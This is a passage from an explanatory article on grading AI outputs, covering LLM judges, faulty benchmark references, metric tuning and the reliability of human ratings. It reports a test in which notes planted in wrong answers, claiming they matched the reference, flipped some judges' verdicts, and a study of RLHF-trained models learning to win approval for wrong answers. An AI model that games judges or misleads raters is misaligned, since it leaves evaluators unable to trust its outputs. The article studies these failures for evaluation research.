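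If $c$ matters this much, better models should need references less, and on JudgeBench the strongest ones hardly seem to need them. With reasoning turned on and no reference, GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%. Krumdick and colleagues tested much older judges, so the gap they measured is probably smaller today for questions that a strong model can work out. But a judge can't work out one shop's returns limit by reasoning, so for facts like that it needs either the reference or the policy itself.

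### Summaries and other tasks with many good answers

A news article has many acceptable summaries because writers can reasonably select different facts. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in summaries from FRANK, a dataset in which people had labelled every sentence as correct or erroneous. They varied only the evidence they gave the model. In this table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error, and a judge that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

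| Evidence besides the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference cut that gain by 0.160, or 82%. With the reference, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% without it, though it didn't miss more errors. Kumar and colleagues think it treated a sentence as unsupported if the reference summary didn't mention the same fact, even when the article did. In the shop's case, a judge that compares product descriptions with the employee's would flag "30 hours of battery life" because the employee wrote about the carrying case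 instead.

On HaluEval's short questions, which each have one correct answer, the same judge did better with a reference answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 without evidence, 0.852 with the background text and 0.919 with the reference alone. Adding the reference to the background text raised the score by 0.051. Some of this advantage is trivial, because the correct answers under review repeated the reference. Repetition doesn't explain all of it, though, because the judge also caught slightly more of the invented answers with the reference (88%) than with the background text (85%).

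The harm on summaries is large, and two reruns of the conditions with a reference gave almost the same figures, but the result comes from one judge and one dataset. Kumar and colleagues changed only the block of evidence in the prompt, so the reference summary replaced the source material. A prompt instructing the judge to take the facts from the article and use the summary only as an example of good length and style might well do much less damage. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of acceptable answers, since one has summaries of long articles and the other has short replies.

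### A second test across task types

Subramanian's decision models allow a separate check, because the same judges also graded RewardBench 2. In this benchmark the judge has to find the best of four responses, and many of the requests have no single checkable answer. Without a reference, the judges either compared the four responses directly or went through a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each one. These are the percentages of correct choices for four of the models:

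| Judge | JudgeBench, direct comparison | JudgeBench, reference | RewardBench 2, direct comparison | RewardBench 2, checklist | RewardBench 2, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 81.0 | 79.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 91.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 75.4 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6 | 91.1 | 75.7 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 88.0 | 57.3 | 71.0 | 68.5 |

Subramanian concludes that a reference helps only when a single correct answer exists. The direction of the results supports this, but "only" is too strong. On RewardBench 2, 11 of the 14 models did worse with a reference than with a checklist, in some cases by less than three points. But ten did better with a reference than when they compared the four responses directly. The other four did worse, and they were the four best at direct comparison, so even a poorly suited reference can help a weak judge.

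References most clearly harm grading on particular kinds of request, such as instructions with precise constraints. On these, Kev-4B chose the best response 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist, where guessing would give 25%. This is probably because Kev-4B was prompted to judge only whether the response's final answer agreed with the reference. If a customer asks for a description of the headphones in exactly 50 words, agreement with another description doesn't show whether the response has 50 words.

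This failure differs from the one on news summaries, where the judge mistook gaps in the reference for errors in the summary. Here the judge may have compared the texts perfectly well, but the comparison was not a valid measure of what the user wanted, so better judges would not fix the problem.

The narrow question can also keep elaborate writing from misleading the judge. Without a reference, Jev's accuracy on RM-Bench, another test with right and wrong responses, was 12.9 points lower when the wrong response was the more elaborate one. With a reference, it was only 0.1 points lower. Polish should have little effect on a judge that checks only the final answer, which is good if the evaluator wants to measure correctness but bad if courtesy counts.

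### Several references, or the source itself

Many tasks have more than one acceptable answer, but few enough to list in the reference. If a shop accepts either an exchange or store credit for faulty headphones, it can include both in the reference and tell the judge to accept either. But according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that have only the references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit, and averaging several judges doesn't help because they all make the same error.

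How far extra references help depends on how varied the acceptable answers are. As a rough illustration, suppose a task has $n$ equally common kinds of good answer, and $m$ people each write one reference without consulting the others. The chance that a good answer matches at least one reference is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m.$$

With two kinds of answer, one reference covers 50% of good answers and three cover 88%. With 20 kinds, one covers 5% and three cover 14%. Asking the writers to produce different answers on purpose would raise that 14% to 15% at most. So extra references are worth writing for the exchange-or-credit question but not for product descriptions.

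For descriptions and summaries, it usually makes more sense to give the judge the source than a reference answer. Kumar and colleagues had three judges decide whether documents supported 1,100 claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but price made little difference to accuracy.

The source can be short. For answers based on retrieved passages, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text. A judge given only those sentences found 98% as many errors as one given the full text, but raised about 10% more false alarms. The shop could therefore check its product descriptions against a few lines of the manufacturer's specification and leave style to human raters or a rubric.

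Translation is an in-between case, because the source passage fixes the meaning but translators can word it in many ways. In the 2025 WMT evaluation task, GPT-4.1 was given the source but no reference. It was better than metrics that use a reference at ranking whole systems, but worse at scoring single passages. These results don't isolate the effect of the reference, because the methods also differ in other ways.

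The reversal may occur because the two kinds of method make different kinds of error. If GPT-4.1's scores for single passages are coarse and noisy, averaging over hundreds of passages cancels out most of the noise. But if one system happens to share the reference translator's habits of phrasing, a word-overlap metric will consistently give that system higher scores, and averaging won't remove the advantage.

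### Tuning to the metric

So far, the developers of the systems under test have not known how evaluators would score them. Once developers tune a system to a metric, the system's score on that metric no longer means the same thing. The simplest way to do this is to generate several answers and submit the one that scores highest.

Suppose the score $S$ is the true quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, where both are normally distributed and independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$. If a system submits the best-scoring of $N$ candidates, the average gains in score and quality are

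$$\Delta S = a_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \Delta Q = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,\Delta S,$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, about 1.77 for 16 candidates. If $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are both 1, the score rises by 2.5 but quality by only 1.25, because the selection favours lucky errors as much as good translations. A rival that really improves by 1.5, and submits its first attempt, gains 1.5 on both. The metric then ranks the tuned system first, although the rival's translations are better.

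A developer can optimise a translation system's output for a metric without seeing the references. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system generates many candidates, scores each one with the metric using the other candidates as stand-in references, and submits the candidate with the highest average score. When the organisers of the 2025 WMT translation competition published a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics, they warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their own candidates. Their official ranking uses human ratings. Switching to a different metric helps only to a limited extent, because metrics trained on the same human ratings may share the same errors.

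The damage depends on the size of the errors. If $\sigma_E$ were a fifth of $\sigma_Q$, 96% of the gain in score would be a real gain in quality. This is another reason to use references for questions with one right answer. In one of Subramanian's tests, judges chose the best of 16 responses to such questions. The 14 decision models, which had a reference, chose a correct response for 87% to 93% of the questions. GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5, which had no reference, did so for 74% and 76%.

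Revising an answer in response to a judge's criticism is also a kind of tuning, and bad criticism can make the answer worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise responses to instructions with constraints that a program could check. The original responses met 84% of the constraints. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the revised responses met 70%. They met 87% when the models were told only to revise, and 90% when the models were given an exact list of the failed constraints. Most real judges see the user's request, but the feedback did nearly as much harm when the judge saw the request without the constraints.

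A system trained against a judge may also learn to produce text that sways the judge. Subramanian added a note to wrong responses claiming that they matched the reference solution and deserved the better rating. Although every judge had instructions to ignore such claims, the note reversed 49% of the correct verdicts of one decision model, Mercury-Decide, 23% of Jev's, and none of DReX-Max's. The judges had no reference in this test, so they could not check the claim.

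## What happens when the reference answer is wrong or outdone?

Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45, but nobody updates the reference answer. The assistant reads the current policy and correctly tells the customer that she can still return her headphones on day 40. A judge that follows the old reference marks this reply as wrong, and judges that follow references more closely make this mistake more often. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with human graders fell from a kappa of 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a wrong one.

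A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. For example, it might mention that a shop exchanges faulty headphones but omit that the shop also offers store credit.

Even a correct and complete reference can be worse than the output it is compared with. "Opened headphones cannot be returned after 30 days" was accurate under the old policy, but a reply that added "the warranty still covers any defects" would have helped the customer more. A judge that only checks for a match gives no credit for the addition, and a word-overlap metric such as BLEU scores the reply lower for it. An employee can correct a wrong reference or add to an incomplete one, but if systems routinely write better answers than the people who write the references, the shop needs another way to grade answers.

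### Error rates in published tests

Audits have found faults in many widely used tests. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues rechecked Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. In *SALUS* (2026), Zhou, Colaco and colleagues examined BIRD, which tests how well systems turn English questions into database queries. OpenAI reported two audits of programming tests, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July).

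| Test | What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, mathematics and reasoning | All 40 references, by hand | 15 wrong or inconsistent (37.5%) |
| HLE | All 2,500 questions, by experts with help from models | 668 confirmed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| BIRD development set | 200 random items, by hand | 68 wrong (34%) |
| BIRD, November 2025 update | All 1,534 items, by a program | About 37% wrong (95% interval 30% to 43%) |
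| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, each by at least six engineers | 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks that a program had flagged | 200 broken according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |

Some of the references are wrong. One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference contains a sign error, arrives at 0 and concludes that there is no triangle.

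Other corrections are more debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece of it. An HLE question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two steps run slightly different calculations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory implies. An engineer could defend the original answer, so an auditor's correction is sometimes a matter of judgement too.

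Most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified come from incomplete references. In this benchmark, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and a program checks each fix by running the reference tests, which came with the original human solution. In 35.5% of the problems that OpenAI audited, the tests required details of the original solution that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the stated problem. Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concerns code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers would reject.

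These percentages are not directly comparable, because the auditors chose their items differently. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, which are more likely than average to be faulty. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty; the audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the test, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and is now labeled "Flawed".

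The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. According to Zhou and colleagues, other audits of BIRD and Spider, a similar test, found error rates from 7% to over 50%. In their own collection of 166 faulty BIRD items, 134 had a wrong query, and most of the rest had another defect, such as an ambiguous question or inconsistent data. Two doctoral students labelled the items independently and agreed on 86% of them, and two professors settled the rest. An error rate of about a third is believable for BIRD, but 37% is more precise than the evidence supports.

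Auditors who examine only failures will also miss wrong reference answers that a model happened to match. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 failures on three physics tests and blamed 148 on the test or its grader. This is strong evidence that the models were better than their scores, but a review of failures could not find errors of that kind.

### The effect on scores

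Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy and $r$ the share of references that are wrong. Suppose the wrong references are spread evenly over easy and hard questions. On the share $1-r$ of questions with correct references, the model gets credit with probability $a$. On the remaining share $r$, it gets credit only if its answer matches the wrong reference, which happens with probability $m$. Its expected score is therefore

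$$S = a(1-r) + rm.$$

For open-ended questions $m$ is usually small, because there are many ways to be wrong. With $r = 0.10$ and $m = 0.02$, a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.857, and one with 0.90 scores 0.812. Both lose about nine points, the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, and their order stays the same. A perfect model would score 0.902.

The share of a model's failures that fall on questions with wrong references is $r(1-m)/(1-S)$, which in this example is 52% for the weaker model and 69% for the stronger one. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" comes from the test, so an evaluator who treats those failures as the model's limits will be misled more often. Real audits fit this pattern. On ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition test, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell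 on images that its checks had flagged as mislabelled.

Correcting the references can raise scores a great deal. When Zhai and colleagues tested models on HLE before and after their repairs, accuracy rose by about 7 to 10 points on the whole test and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the test. That share is smaller than the 46% of questions the team revised because some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect the score.

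Part of this gain may be circular. Models helped flag suspicious questions and propose repairs, so the new answers may lean towards the ones that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

The formula can also show that a score is too high. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a test in which models sort scanned documents into categories, and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. A model that sorted every document correctly would score about 89.5%, yet the best reported score is 98.8%. Even if the model with that score is right on every correctly labelled document, it must match at least $(0.988-0.895)/0.105$, or about 89%, of the wrong labels. It presumably learned the labellers' mistakes from training data that contains the same ones.

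### When errors change the ranking

For two models, the formula gives a score gap of

$$S_1 - S_2 = (1-r)(a_1-a_2) + r(m_1-m_2).$$

If both models match wrong references equally often, the second term is zero, and the better model stays ahead, apart from chance variation. The worse model overtakes it when $r(m_2-m_1)$ is larger than $(1-r)(a_1-a_2)$. With 10% of references wrong and a true gap of 5 points, the worse model would have to match wrong references 45 percentage points more often, which is unlikely for open-ended answers. With 37% wrong and a true gap of 1 point, it would only have to match them about 1.7 percentage points more often.

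One reason for such a difference is that a model may have seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter in training from the software's release history. A more capable model that had not been trained on that history would probably have failed.

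Another reason is tuning to a particular kind of test. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied tests in which a model picks the best of two or more responses. $m$ is much higher in these tests because, when there are only two responses, a model that makes a mistake on a mislabeled item always matches the wrong label. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with probable mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. If 10% of the labels were wrong, that difference would add 4 points to its score. Land and Bikel cannot tell whether the model had seen the test data or its developers had over-tuned it.

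Incomplete references may distort rankings more than wrong ones do. Few systems make the same mistake as a wrong reference, but every system tends to favor some right answers over others. Suppose an exchange and store credit are both correct answers to 10% of the shop's questions, but the references mention only an exchange. An assistant that always offers an exchange passes these questions, and one that always offers store credit fails them. Their scores differ by 10 points although their answers are equally good.

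The HLE repairs narrowed Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 across all the text questions from 5.6 points to 3.5. On the text questions whose wording or answer needed correction, the repairs reversed the ranking. Claude led by 20.0% to 14.4% before the repairs and trailed by 50.2% to 52.5% afterwards.

On BIRD, Zhou and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably tell the leading system apart from the next 20. Correcting one faulty item can change the gap between two systems by at most two items, when one system gains a correct answer and the other loses one. They assume that all 564 items they estimate to be faulty have this maximum effect, each in a random direction. The standard deviation of the total change is then $2\sqrt{564}/1534$, or 3.1 percentage points. A gap therefore has to exceed 5.09 points for 95% confidence, but the top systems are only 1 to 3 points apart.

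The assumption about size is very pessimistic, because leading systems probably give the same answer to many of the faulty items, and correcting those items leaves the gap unchanged. If only a quarter of the corrections mattered, the threshold would be about 2.5 points. But the assumption of random directions is optimistic, because a system that is consistently better at matching wrong queries gets an advantage that doesn't cancel out. It is safest to treat differences of a point or two on BIRD as uninformative. Smaller error rates can also matter when the best systems have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a test of word meanings on which the best systems are within a point of one another, so a few per cent of wrong labels can determine their order.

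### Human translations that systems have overtaken

Translation offers the best evidence on whether systems outdo the reference, because the WMT organisers have professional raters mark errors in the human translation as well as in the systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects these results. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three. The best human translation that year came second from Japanese to Chinese, sixth from English to German and eighth from English to Spanish.

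The language pairs changed from year to year, so part of the fall may come from different languages, texts or translators. Only English to German appears in all three years, and there the human translation ranked first in the first two years and sixth in the third. The exception in 2023 was Chinese to English, where the human translation ranked twelfth of sixteen, which probably reflects a poor translation more than outstanding machines.

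Kim and colleagues also report that between 19% and 87% of the human-translated passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. A reference with many errors can still be better than the systems' translations. The 2022 Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its passages but ranked first, because the systems made more errors or worse ones.

A metric that rewards similarity to the reference can give too low a score to a translation that improves on the reference. If the human translator wrote the wrong name and the system wrote the right one, the system loses points. Kim and colleagues tested how metrics handle such cases by keeping each machine translation fixed and corrupting its reference in one of seven ways, such as adding an unrelated sentence, reversing the meaning or changing "Vicente Siso" to "Pablo Picasso". A metric failed if it scored the translation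 higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one.

Most corruptions rarely raised the scores, but swapping names raised them for 98% of passages with chrF, 95% with BERTScore, 27% with xCOMET and 23% with MetricX-24. The last two metrics, which are trained on human ratings, did worse when only one name was wrong, as in most name errors in real references. Their scores then rose for 38% and 30% of passages. With swapped names, up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order under chrF, and at most 3 did under xCOMET or MetricX-24.

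Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name. This conclusion is too strong for the two trained metrics, whose scores did not rise for about three-quarters of the passages. The chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, which is hard to explain because changing a name in the reference should leave its overlap with an unchanged translation about the same or slightly lower. The corrupted references, which GPT-5.5 produced, probably differed from the originals in other ways. The effect on real rankings should also be smaller, since name errors make up only 3% to 15% of the reference errors in the three data sets that count them.

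### Auditing and repair

Rechecking every reference is slow, so auditors increasingly use models to find the suspicious ones. Zhou and colleagues had four models write a query for each BIRD item. Their program compares the results with those of the reference query and estimates how reliable each model is on each kind of query. On 298 items with hand-checked labels, it flagged 93% of the faulty references and 11% of the correct ones.

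Because the program makes errors of both kinds, the share it flags is not the true error rate. In the November 2025 update it flagged 37.2% of the items. On a hand-checked sample of that version, it caught 86% of the faulty items and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct ones, so the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{0.372-0.09}{0.86-0.09} \approx 0.37.$$

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out here, but they need not do so on another test.

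When models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, their agreement is evidence against the reference, but not proof. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and err independently, all four will agree on a wrong answer in at most 1.5% of cases. But models do not err independently, and their unanimous answers on medical exam questions were wrong far more often than that. Zhou and colleagues' program also did worst on items with inconsistent data, finding only 4 of 7, because every model worked from the same flawed tables.

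Land and Bikel use a different signal that needs only the results of many models. Stronger models normally match a reference more often than weaker ones, so a reference is suspect if stronger models match it less often. They applied this check to 114 models on seven tests. GPT-5.4, using the verdicts of several strong models, classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled, so the figure partly measures agreement among models. Land and Bikel also found that the makers of newer tests had copied many of the errors from older ones.

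People should therefore make the final decision. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* recommends that models propose corrections and independent experts decide on them under a fixed rule. For HLE, two expert teams proposed repairs separately and a third group settled on the final version. They marked 689 questions as uncertain instead of guessing.

Human review doesn't catch every error either. BIRD's maintainers had five doctoral students and engineers from industry review the benchmark, but 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample remained unchanged. SWE-bench Verified was a repaired version of an older test, and three developers had reviewed each problem. In February, OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent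 of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of those tasks, in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

An evaluator who can't repair a whole test can audit a random sample to estimate $r$ and $m$, then solve the formula for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{S-rm}{1-r}.$$

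The sample has to be random. If the shop audits only the replies that its judge marked wrong, it will overestimate both $r$ and its assistant's accuracy. The shop can still ask the judge to report references that look wrong, as long as an employee checks each one against the policy.

### Machine-built references

If machines now translate better than the people who write the references, evaluators could use machine translations as references instead. The organisers of the 2026 WMT competition had no human references for ten of their language pairs. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, describe how they built replacements for those pairs and six others:

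1. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, most of them under several different prompts.
2. Three reference-free metrics scored every translation.
3. A program selected one translation per document, relying mainly on the metric MetricX-24.
4. GPT-5.5 repaired the weakest selections, and the program kept 29 of the repaired versions.

The first version of the program often selected text in the wrong language. It chose Russian translations for 51 of the 198 documents meant to be translated into Kazakh, because the metrics scored fluent Russian higher than correct Kazakh. A language-identification program flagged 154 documents in total as being in the wrong language, nine of them in error. Kanojia and colleagues then eliminated the problem by adding a penalty for the wrong language.

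The finished machine-built references worked about as well as human ones for ranking systems. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF and compared the result with the raters' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.83 with the machine-built references and 0.82 with the human ones, so in both cases roughly 91% of the pairs of systems were in the same order as in the raters' ranking.

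When the program chose a specialised open model's translation as the reference, human raters scored it 14 to 17 points out of 100 below the strongest systems. A reference can apparently be worse than the best systems and still help to rank systems of widely varying quality, as long as good translations resemble it more than bad ones do. It is much less suited to ranking the best systems against each other.

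Circularity also does the most damage among the leading systems. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of any system, but human raters placed it eighth. It had supplied 23% of the references, so its score partly measured how closely its output matched its own references. Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of every reference, so other evaluators can leave out those that came from a system under test or a closely related one.

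### Grading without the reference

The remaining option is to grade against the source alone, with a reference-free metric or an LLM judge. A wrong reference then can't affect the score, and a translation can score higher than the human one. But reference-free metrics can also miss serious errors, as the Russian translations in place of Kazakh ones show.

Combining reference-based and reference-free metrics offers limited help. Kim and colleagues paired xCOMET with its reference-free counterpart. Averaging the two scores cannot fix any mistaken comparison, because corrupting the reference does not change the reference-free score. Taking the lower score cut failures on references with one swapped name from 38% to 21%, but only by ignoring the reference for 55% to 80% of the passages. A large difference between the scores was a good sign of some corruptions, such as untranslated text, but for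 swapped names it was no better than chance.

Whether to drop the reference depends on what it contributes. The shop's judge needs the reference for the returns limit, so the shop should correct it. A reference translation mainly adds one person's wording, and WMT's organisers could see that this wording was worse than the systems' output because their raters scored both. Any evaluator can make the same comparison on a small sample. If the raters regularly prefer the output, similarity to the reference is no longer a good target.

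## When can human ratings be trusted?

Asking raters whether a system's output beats the reference helps only if the raters can tell which is better. The rater in the headphones example could recognise a rude reply but not a wrong returns limit. How well raters can judge also depends on who they are and what they can look up.

### What an overall score misses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what influences the single overall score a rater gives a text. They had crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. Hosking and colleagues then used regression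 to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

Refusals lowered the raters' scores most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request lowered them much less, so a text could contain a false statement and still score well. The raters may have noticed these errors and not minded, or they may have missed them, and the regression can't distinguish between the two. The regression may also understate the penalty for factual errors, because raters agreed least about them (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, against 0.94 for refusals), and noisy marks make an effect look smaller.

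Hosking and colleagues planted some answers that a model had written for a different request, and the raters scored these below the genuine answer over 97% of the time, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the raters' mistakes. But the raters also marked the planted answers as false and self-contradictory more often, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. They had probably formed an overall impression first and let it influence the separate marks. Similarly, in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluating several chatbots often mixed up correctness, relevance and support from sources, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Splitting a score into criteria therefore does not guarantee that people judge each one separately.

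In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Measured against these checks, the crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' normal ones, but the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a fully independent standard.

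### Confidence and the ability to check

Newer experiments also find that raters use confidence as a substitute for checking. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Each answer was labeled as high or low confidence, and both labels appeared on right and wrong answers. Average perceived accuracy was 3.77 with the high-confidence label and 3.62 with the low-confidence label. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Both the label and actual correctness therefore had only a small effect, about a sixth of a standard deviation.

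*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested both tone and the ability to check. Its 210 participants judged whether an AI model's moves in a puzzle were correct. About 52% of the moves were wrong, so a perfect judge would have given an average rating of about 48 out of 100.

| What participants saw | Average perceived correctness | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain messages from the model | 77.6 | 79.0% |
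| Messages hedged where the move was wrong | 56.1 | 73.7% |
| Messages hedged where the model was uncertain | 61.5 | 60.1% |
| The puzzle board | 53.7 | 64.8% |

People were better at telling right moves from wrong ones when they could see the board. They did about as well when the hedges were on the actual mistakes. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes, made people more doubtful but did not improve their judgment as much. Even when they could see the board, people rejected about a third of the correct moves.

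A rater's attitude towards chatbots also matters. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people looked for answers with a chatbot's help. Those who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, did worse when the chatbot was wrong. A company that recruits its assistant's most enthusiastic users as raters may therefore get a panel that is bad at finding the assistant's mistakes.

### Systems trained on approval

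Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that people rate highly, usually by using a second model that predicts the ratings. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training can teach the model to produce it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage at hand, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

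| Task | Training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted votes from a public leaderboard | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the outputs. Raters put no less effort into checking the programs the model wrote after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Some of those programs were wrong but passed every test a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

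A simple formula shows what this does to an evaluation. Let $a$ be the share of a system's answers that are correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that raters approve and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. The approval rate is then

$$A = as + (1-a)f.$$

Suppose raters approve 80% of the correct answers from each of two systems ($s = 0.80$). The first system is right 60% of the time and raters approve 41% of its wrong answers, so its approval rate is 64%. The second is less accurate, at 50%, but raters approve 65% of its wrong answers, so its approval rate is higher, at about 73%.

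Researchers dispute how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original study's code. It cut the passages so short that the model in training could not have answered 86% to 88% of the questions, and the model that supplied the reward never saw the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right even though it has little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a reply published alongside the critique, Wen's side argued that withholding the passage was realistic because people with little time can't check long texts either.

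The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models, at least in the set-up that Chandna and colleagues reran. They did not repeat the human study, and their findings do not change its result, which was that motivated people given three minutes approved about two-thirds of the convincing wrong answers they saw. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in a marketplace test.

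### Votes on public leaderboards

The best-known source of human preferences is Arena, also called LMArena and originally Chatbot Arena. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes how it works. A user types a request and sees answers from two anonymous models, then can pick the better answer, declare a tie or call both bad. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. People choose whether to use the site and whether to vote, so the votes come from a self-selected group.

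Analysts usually fit such votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $\theta$. To correct for style, they add a term for a visible difference between the two answers, such as length:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma x)}}$$

Here $x$ is how much longer A's answer is and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. According to *SciArena* (2025), $\gamma$ was 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena, which compares systems that search the web. If $x$ is in standard deviations, as is common in these models, a $\gamma$ of 0.25 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer wins 56% of the time.

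Without the correction, a system whose answers are always that much longer gets a higher $\theta$ because of their length. The increase is about 43 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which can easily change the order of systems of similar strength. The correction assigns the effect of length to $\gamma$ instead.

But if longer answers win because they contain something useful, correcting for length also removes credit that the system has earned. The formula doesn't distinguish padding from substance, and it corrects only for features that somebody has measured. It doesn't correct for a confident tone or for a false statement that the voter could not check.

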